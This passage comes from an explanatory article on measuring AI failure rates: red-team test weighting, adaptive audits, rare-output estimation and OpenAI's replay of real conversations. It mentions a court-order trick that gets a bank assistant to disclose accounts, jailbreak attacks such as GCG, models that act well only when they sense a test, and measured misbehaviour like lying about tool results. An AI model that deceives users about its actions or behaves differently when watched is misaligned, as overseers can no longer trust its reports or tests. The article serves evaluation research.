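Σ t(S) × [μ(S)/t(S)] × V(S) = Σ μ(S) × V(S)

The weighted failure rate therefore equals the deployment rate on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. With 1,000 tests, the 800 in A produce about 320 failures, which count as 320 × 0.00125 = 0.4. The other 200 produce 0.02 failures on average, which count as 0.1. The weighted total is 0.5 failures in 1,000 tests, or 1 in 2,000.

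The figure of 0.02 failures is an average over many runs. In any single run, there is a 98% chance that none of the 200 tests outside A fail, and the estimate is then about 0.04%, a fifth too low. If one test does fail, the estimate is about 0.54%, about eleven times the true rate. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but the bank runs the exercise only once.

The more serious problem is that 200 tests are too few to rule out a failure rate far above the true overall rate. If the assistant failed in 1.5% of conversations outside A, the bank would still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 200 tests. So the bank can only say, with 95% confidence, that the rate outside A is below about 1.5%, which is 30 times the true overall rate.

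The 800 tests in A did little to improve the estimate of the deployment rate. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, the same as if the bank had tested 1,000 conversations drawn at random from its traffic. A better design is Neyman allocation, which gives each category tests in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. Here, that would put about 5% of the tests in A and 95% elsewhere, almost the reverse of what refinement produces, and roughly halve the standard error. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists an approximate version of this rule among recent methods for testing language models on a fixed budget.

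Skewed sampling helps more when nearly all the failures lie in the categories that the tester oversamples. Williams and colleagues suggest it for failures too rare to study with a plain sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, but it might if the tester oversamples risky conversations. The tester then corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

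### What the weights leave out

Computing the weights requires the traffic shares, but a sample of logs gives only rough estimates for small categories. Errors in sorting conversations into categories can make the deployment estimate even less accurate. If a program wrongly put 0.5% of all other conversations into A, the measured share of A would be about 0.6%, and the estimated deployment rate would be five times too high.

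The weights also correct only the mix of categories, not the mix of conversations within each one. The 40% in category A has to come from a fair sample of customers who cite court orders, but the auditor invents such customers and keeps the versions that work. Wording alone can greatly change the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful of the 25 versions.

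A category without tests has no weight, because its share of the tests is zero. Suppose 0.5% of the bank's customers write in Welsh, the assistant fails in 20% of their conversations, and the auditor writes only in English. The Welsh conversations would triple the deployment failure rate, from 0.05% to 0.15%, and reweighting the English tests could not reveal the increase. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the test distribution to the deployment distribution, a test without failures puts no upper limit on the deployment rate, because the failures could lie in inputs that make up almost all of the traffic and almost none of the tests.

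### The highest score is usually too high

Picking the category with the worst result introduces another error, because chance alone can make the auditor report a weak spot where none exists. Suppose the auditor tries 100 categories with 16 conversations each, and the assistant's true failure rate is 10% in every one. There is an 82% chance that at least one category shows five or more failures, a rate of at least 31%. With 6,400 categories, the number Rahn and colleagues' search budget allowed, there is a 96% chance that the worst one shows at least seven failures, a rate of at least 44%.

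The category with the highest measured failure rate usually has a higher true rate than average, since categories differ. Its measured rate still overstates its true rate, because the search favours categories where the model is weak and the sample happened to contain more failures than expected. Importance weights do not correct this, because they multiply the inflated rate by the category's share of deployment traffic.

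Testing with new conversations from the chosen category removes this bias, so the failure rate will normally fall. A bank that has changed the assistant in the meantime can easily mistake this fall for a successful repair, so it should also run the new conversations on the old version.

### When two success rates can be compared

Many reports use attack success rates only to compare, for instance to show that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these comparisons are often invalid too, even though they may seem to avoid the problem of unknown traffic shares. For a comparison to be valid, they say, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities accurately.

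One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two attacks on the chat model Llama 2. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG collected only one. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

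They also tested how often repeated sampling produces harmful replies without any attack. They sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain requests from another study, at a setting that makes replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study scored 88% with about the same number of tries, though with a different judge.

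Refinement can break the first condition less visibly. If the bank lets the auditor refine its tests separately against two models, each model gets a different mix of tests, so the two failure rates measure different things. Running one fixed set on both models solves this, provided the set was not refined against either one.

The accuracy condition concerns the judge as well as the prompts. If the true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate is

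measured rate = (share of real failures detected) × α + (false alarm rate) × (1 − α).

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

The formula also shows why a judge that works well in red teaming can be useless for measuring a deployment rate. Suppose the bank's judge detects 95% of real failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good replies. On the refined set, where the true failure rate is 32%, it reports 31%. On a random sample of traffic, where the true rate is 0.05%, it reports about 1%, and over 95% of the failures it reports are false alarms. People would have to check every reported failure before the bank could use the number.

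### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) showed when red teaming can produce a sound estimate. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a small language model produce a particular next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

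Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods search for inputs that make the token more likely, much as an auditor searches for failures. They then weight each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the search. Wu and Hilton point out that this weighting can turn any red-teaming method into an estimator, as long as the ratio can be computed. They could compute it because they had defined the input distribution themselves, token by token, but the bank usually can't compute either probability.

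These methods also fail if the search never finds an input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, which avoids this problem. This approach beat plain sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling.

Later work examines complete replies from larger models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates the probability of a bad reply to each test query and extrapolates from the ten highest values. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, it used a sample of 900 to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries and that attackers do not adapt.

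Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies instead of the queries:

1. Make an unsafe copy of the target by steering its internal activity away from refusals.
2. Sample replies to a query from the copy, which produces harmful ones far more often.
3. Weight each harmful reply by the probability that the target would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

Both probabilities can be computed because a language model assigns one to every token it writes. The copy must be able to write anything the target can, and mixing some of the target's probabilities into the copy's guarantees this. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. However, it requires access to the model's weights.

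Small probabilities of a harmful reply can add up over many samples. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

These methods give much better estimates of how likely the target is to fail on a given message, but they don't measure how often customers send it. Angell and colleagues leave it to future work to model ordinary users' messages and estimate failure rates across them.

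### When past traffic is the wrong reference

For deliberate misuse, matching tests to past traffic can be a mistake, because attackers choose whatever inputs work. If someone posts the court-order trick on a forum and category A grows from 0.1% of traffic to 5%, the deployment rate rises from 0.05% to 2%, even though the assistant has not changed. Wu and Hilton study rare failures partly because attackers can make rare inputs common.

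Attackers can also try again. If each attempt in category A succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others, a thief who makes five attempts has a 92% chance of getting someone's account details. The average of 1 in 2,000 is irrelevant to both the thief and the affected customer. On this view, a refined set that concentrates on category A is closer to the real threat than a random sample of last month's conversations.

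Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But a set of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers send. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this, because there is no large public collection of real attack traffic.

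The argument is sound for attackers who adapt, but it does not make the refined set's 32% a meaningful rate. The relevant rate for such an attacker is the success rate of the best strategy that the threat model allows, within limits such as the number of attempts before the bank locks the account. The 40% in category A is evidence about one strategy, and a better auditor might find one that works 90% of the time. The 32% also includes the tests outside A, which no informed attacker would try.

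The argument also does not apply to people who are not attacking the model. A daughter asking whether her father's pension has arrived will not try 50 wordings until one works. The number of people affected by such failures depends on how often customers ask questions like hers, so the tests have to reflect real traffic.

| Threat model | What the bank needs to know | What the tests should cover |
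|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers get bad advice or the wrong details | How many customers this affects each month | Recent traffic in its real proportions, or a skewed sample with known weights |
| Relatives or former partners try one plausible story | How many try, and how many succeed | Real attempts of this kind, updated as the stories change |
| A thief adapts until something works | Whether any permitted approach works, and how many attempts it takes | The strongest attacks that the thief's access allows |
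| A failure would be unacceptable even once | Whether it can happen at all | The worst cases that the testers can find, however rare |

The last two rows also apply to a target that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that checks for signs of whether it is in training or in deployment. A sample of past conversations might not contain the sign that triggers its bad behavior, so testers would need a much wider range of situations than the logs contain.

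Most products face several of these threats at once, so the bank needs separate test sets and should report their results separately. In the simplified bank example, it would report an estimated five disclosures a day at the current mix of traffic. It would also report that a thief who knows the court-order trick and gets five attempts will probably succeed.

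## What adaptively chosen tests can establish

An ordinary significance test assumes that the testers decided how many tests to run, and how to choose them, before seeing any results. An automated auditor decides both as it goes, so false alarms occur more often than the stated error rate implies.

Suppose the bank requires its assistant to handle at least 90% of each kind of conversation correctly, and it handles exactly 90% of those with carers correctly. The testers run 20 of these conversations and report a fault if five or more fail, which happens by chance 4.3% of the time. If fewer fail, they run 20 more and report a fault if at least eight of all 40 have failed. On its own, the second test would also have a false alarm rate below 5%, but the two together have a rate of 6.7%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* points out that testers who check after every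 conversation and set no limit on how many they run are certain to report a fault eventually.

Moving between categories also makes false alarms more likely. If the assistant is right exactly 90% of the time with each of 12 kinds of customer, and the testers run the 20-conversation test on each, they have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Two hypotheses about an audit

The researchers behind *Adaptive auditing* work out what such a search can still prove. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs S that makes up at least a share ε of traffic and on which the target's average score is below a threshold q. For tests with only two outcomes, the average score is the pass rate, A(S) = 1 − V(S). They then set up two null hypotheses, which are statements that the data may refute:

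- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Every S with μ(S) ≥ ε has A(S) ≥ q.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that this auditor's strategy works. At some point in its first m tests, it settles on groups with A(S) < q and chooses only such groups from then on.

An audit can show that the target has a failure mode by refuting the model's null hypothesis. If it refutes the auditor's null hypothesis instead, that shows only that the target has passed this particular audit.

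The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist, but both are false if a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it. As the budget m grows without limit, exactly one is true if the auditor is consistent, meaning that its chosen groups eventually have pass rates below q whenever a failure mode exists. Some strategies that keep exploring all of the traffic meet this condition. An auditor that writes only in English does not, because it would never find a failure mode among the bank's Welsh-speaking customers. Real budgets are finite, so a passed audit is convincing only to the extent that the auditor was likely to find a failure mode within its budget if one existed.

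### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

The researchers test these hypotheses with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the testers stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares this measure to a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

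The simplest version multiplies likelihood ratios. Let Y be the result of a test, and p(Y; γ) the probability of that result when the pass rate is γ. After t tests, the wealth is

E_t = ∏ p(Y_k; q − δ) / p(Y_k; q), multiplied over k = 1 to t,

where δ is a separation that the testers choose in advance. With a required pass rate q of 0.9 and a separation of 0.2, each failure multiplies the wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The sequence fail, pass, fail, fail takes the wealth from 1 to 3, 2.33, 7 and finally 21.

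If the true pass rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the pass rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. In such a game, the chance of ever reaching c times the original stake is at most 1/c. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes this result, called Ville's inequality, as the basis of these methods. The chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake is therefore at most 5%, so when the gambler has 21 times the stake, the bank can reject the null hypothesis that the model's pass rate is at least 90%, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true.

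The auditor may switch from carers to executors at any point, because no category offers a favourable bet if the null hypothesis about the model is true. The testers may also stop when their wealth is 7 and resume a month later. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that multiplying that wealth by the result of a fresh batch gives another valid measure of evidence.

This freedom makes the evidence weaker. If the testers had planned exactly four conversations, an ordinary test would have put the probability of three or more failures at 0.4%. The bet also works better when failures are more frequent. If the true pass rate in the chosen group is 70%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 conversations. At 80% it takes about 160, and above 81% the wealth tends to shrink, even though a pass rate of 85% is still a failure mode.

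Early losses also make the target harder to reach. An auditor that sees 20 passes first has less than a penny left, and then needs eight failures in a row, instead of three, to reach 20. The researchers' best method therefore splits the stake among bets that start at different times, and adjusts δ to the failures seen so far.

The auditor's null hypothesis takes longer to reject. Before test m, the auditor might still find a failure mode, so no valid method can reject the hypothesis that early more often than its error rate allows. From test m onwards, a second gambler bets on passes. With a separation of 0.05, this gambler needs 56 passes in a row to reach 20. The audit ends when either gambler reaches 20.

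### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The required accuracy was 85%, and some of the simulated models had a failure mode in chemistry. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and each setting was run 100 times. An auditor that already knew the location of the failure mode needed only 15 to 25 questions to prove it. Adaptive auditors, which had to find the failure mode, did much better than auditors with a fixed plan. No method reported a failure mode when none existed.

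The fixed plans also show how a passed audit can mislead. They often missed the fault in chemistry, so faulty models frequently passed.

The second experiment audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. Experts had checked it on 81 notes in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the required 83%. Over 40 repetitions of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories with no advance information about which ones were weak.

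### Where the conversations come from

In the tests with the clinical notes and the 448 science questions, the auditor chose from existing cases. In another version of the first experiment, a language model wrote the questions instead. The 5% guarantee requires each test to be a random draw from real traffic within the group the auditor has chosen, so it may not hold when the auditor writes its own scenarios.

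Suppose the bank's assistant handles 95% of real executors correctly, and no other group falls below 90%. The auditor writes tests about executors who are due in court in ten minutes and find every branch closed, and the assistant handles only 60% of these correctly. The gambler's wealth then grows by two thirds per test on average and typically passes 20 after about ten tests. The bank would reject a true hypothesis almost every time while reporting a 5% error rate. The failures may be real, but the 60% pass rate describes the executors in the auditor's tests rather than the bank's real ones.

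The auditor also has to know that its group is large enough. The experiments set the minimum size, ε, at 5% of traffic, but claims of legal authority make up only 0.2% of the bank's traffic. The bank could lower ε, but it would then need evidence that every group the auditor bets on meets the new minimum.

The researchers acknowledge both difficulties in an appendix. They recommend describing the result in terms of the generator's distribution when an auditor generates its own cases. A failure mode found this way may be rarer than ε in the population, and a passed audit applies only to the generator's distribution, which is biased relative to the population. The bank could keep the original guarantee by letting the auditor choose the category and then drawing a matching conversation at random from its logs.

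A poor judge can cause the same error as a poor generator. If the assistant is right 95% of the time but the judge marks 6% of its good replies as failures, the measured pass rate is about 89%. The gambler can then win by betting on the judge's mistakes.

### What a clean result shows

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. If the bank runs 1,000 random conversations without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 10,000 conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 30 failures daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the bank would need about 6,000 conversations without a failure.

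The rule assumes that the testers count every test. A team that restarts its count after each failure will eventually get 1,000 passes in a row, even if the failure rate is high.

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring safety in deployment from a test: enough tests, test inputs that represent deployment, and safe behaviour that extends beyond the particular wordings tested. For the first condition, Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a lower rate of r × p. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

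Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]ⁿ.

With 520 clean tests, p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, Λ is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Testers need about −ln τ / (p × (1 − r)) clean tests to multiply the odds by τ or less, where τ is below 1. The table gives Kaur's figures for r = 0.5.

| Clean tests needed to | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
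|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Have at most a 5% chance of a clean result at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The same formula gives the lowest failure rate that a test budget can address. With at most 100,000 tests, a clean result reduces the odds by less than half if the failure rate p is below about 1 in 72,000.

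Kaur also concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 tests and p = 1%, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. But both results favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures. The comparison therefore does not mean that a clean result could outweigh a failure found elsewhere. A single reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, and no number of passes can rule that out.

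Most red-team tests are not independent, which makes clean results even weaker evidence. Suppose the bank's 1,000 conversations consist of 40 stories with 25 variants each, and results within a story have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to about 294 independent tests. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%, although Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

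If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole adaptive attack as one trial. The e-process can count each conversation as a separate test because each is a fresh random draw, even though the auditor used earlier results to choose the category.

One trial can still be informative if the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. In an invented example, Kaur supposes that an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their earlier value. If the attack instead succeeded on 85% of safe models, a failure would lower the odds by only a third. A high success rate on unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attack reassuring. Testers need to try the attack on a model known to be unsafe and also estimate how often it succeeds on acceptable ones.

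Kaur applied these calculations to eight public test sets with between 250 and 2,100 items. On seven of them, a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. None of the eight gives the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models with failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. The largest gives a 59% chance, and AdvBench gives 23%. The failure rates are assumed and two of the sets don't measure harmful replies, so this audit covers the tests' sample sizes, not their quality. Kaur also reviewed nine published safety documents from AI companies. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both failures and tests, and none of the documents reported how strongly the tests were correlated.

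### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

A red team usually finds some failures, repairs them and wants to know what it has missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next conversation will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species.

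The method again uses bets. For each candidate probability u, a gambler's wealth is multiplied after each test by

1 + λ × (u − N),

where N is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. A long run without new kinds makes the gambler rich and rules out large values of u. Testers can check the bound after every conversation and stop when it is low enough.

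Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. A 10% bound is only modest assurance, because at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. A version that used a cheap, imperfect judge and checked only some of its verdicts needed 896 reliable labels instead of 3,045, but took 8,943 sessions.

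The sessions must come from the deployment distribution, or from one that differs from it in a known way. In the second case, the method requires importance weights with an upper limit. The bank could limit the weights to 5 by drawing a fifth of its tests at random from ordinary traffic. But it would still need to know the weight of every other test, and it cannot calculate weights for conversations the auditor invented.

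### Forecasting failures at larger scale

A clean result treats a reply that was nearly harmful the same as one that was perfectly safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the difference to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The method converts each query's probability p of a bad reply to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. In practice, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. An invented example with a factor of 0.75 shows the effect:

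| How rare the query is | −ln p | Probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

Forecasts of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 dangerous requests, made from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries across four Claude models, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, though a few very large misses could account for that. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the others.

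For most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues replaced it with their estimate of the probability of any harmful reply. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the set at random, so both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, and the result is little evidence that the method would work on new kinds of request.

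Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others.

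Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast's error has several sources. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true curve bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of query is missing from the test but present in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. At the bank, court orders appear in 0.1% of conversations, so a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and the line would then describe only the other customers. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a small model had to protect a password, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60.

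Other extrapolation methods can err in the opposite direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method, QLD, overestimates probabilities most for the rarest events.

Refined tests are unsuitable for this kind of forecast, because the method uses each score's rank to estimate how rare it is. The riskiest of 1,000 random conversations is roughly a one-in-a-thousand case, but if an auditor has refined the conversations, the riskiest could be one in a million, or something no customer would ever write.

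A search can estimate how rare a behaviour is if it starts from a distribution with known probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers, keep those with the worst results, and look for similar prompts that do at least as badly. If the search keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the final group reach the target level of severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. They used this method to measure how often models write extremely long replies, with as few as 200 tests. But the search builds each prompt by choosing tokens close to random points, so they present the results as a common scale for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

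## Replaying real conversations to check the tests against deployment

If the bank wants to change the model behind its assistant, last month's conversations are a good sample of what customers will ask the new one. The bank can give the new model the same messages and count how often the model discloses the wrong account. The bank doesn't have to invent customers, and each kind of request comes up about as often as it does in real use.

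OpenAI replays real ChatGPT conversations in a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested the method by using it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then comparing the forecasts with how often they did after release. They also compared the method with other forecasts, including one based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Choosing prompts because they caused past failures skews a test set much as refinement does, so this comparison is the most direct test available of whether such prompts can predict failures in deployment.

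### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample. The program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps the conversation up to and including each message, which is called the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close to the real product as possible.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
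4. Forecast. The researchers fix a judge's instructions for each kind of failure. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. Check. After release, the same judge reads real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per prefix because the rest of the recording may not fit that reply. If the old assistant asked for a customer's date of birth and the new one refuses to help, the customer's recorded next message, "4 March 1961", no longer makes sense. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes that a recorded session does not determine what the user should say once a replayed agent behaves differently. A language model could play the customer from there, but part of the conversation would then be invented again. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating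 several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.

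The data come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. They also exclude everything sent through the API, the service that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A bank's assistant would normally run through the API, so the bank would have to replay its own logs.

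Another limit is that the same judge produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast can still look accurate. The check therefore shows how well replay predicts the failure rates found by the judge, which may differ from the true rates.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

The Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

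The whole difference comes from extremism, where replay was right and the Challenging Prompts wrong three times, and violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime), where this happened twice. No model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so they predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without these ties, the Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases, so they can give some idea of the direction of change if models fail some of them. In the other 14 comparisons, where production rates barely moved, replay was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times.

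Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by replaying conversations with both the old and the new model and comparing the two rates. Errors that affect both replays in the same way cancel out, so the direction is easier to forecast than the rate itself.

### Predicting how often failures will happen

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

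| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The GPT-5.2 column also serves as the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. Replay did not beat that forecast overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common failures, and without the fabricated-facts category, replay would have had the better average. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A no-change forecast does well in categories where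 little changes, but nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

To forecast production rates from the Challenging Prompts, the researchers fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, relating each category's failure rate on these hard prompts to its production rate for the three earlier models. Replay was more accurate than these forecasts in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Those forecasts were worst in categories with few hard-prompt failures. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The production rate was 11.4, and replay had predicted 12.0. For harassment, however, the hard-prompt forecast of 47.6 was closer to the production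 rate than replay's.

OpenAI has since published both kinds of result for newer models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model fails 17.8% of the hard prompts for harassment, while the replay estimate for harassment is about 0.056% of replies, some 320 times lower. When GPT-5.5 also seemed to have become worse on hate, OpenAI investigated and found that the judge had been flagging translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. According to the card, the replay estimates are also sometimes significantly biased.

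### Where the forecasts went wrong

Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model does a sum with its browser tool and behaves as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted that this would become rarer, but the true rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

A forecast like this can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations once these were available. This replay used the right prefixes, so any remaining difference from production, apart from chance, came from the simulated environment. They also compared it with the original replay, which used GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment, so any difference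 between the two replays came from the prefixes.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment therefore contributed at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT.

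The small effect of the prefixes is encouraging, because the bank cannot know next month's messages but can copy its own software exactly. However, the GPT-5.4 conversations date from the model's first few weeks, when users may not yet have found new uses for it. Failure rates also typically drifted more while a single model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this drift, but the drift still suggests that testers should replay recent conversations instead of sampling evenly from several months.

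Replay largely solved the problem of models detecting that they were being tested. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's session is harder to replay because its actions depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of some network services.

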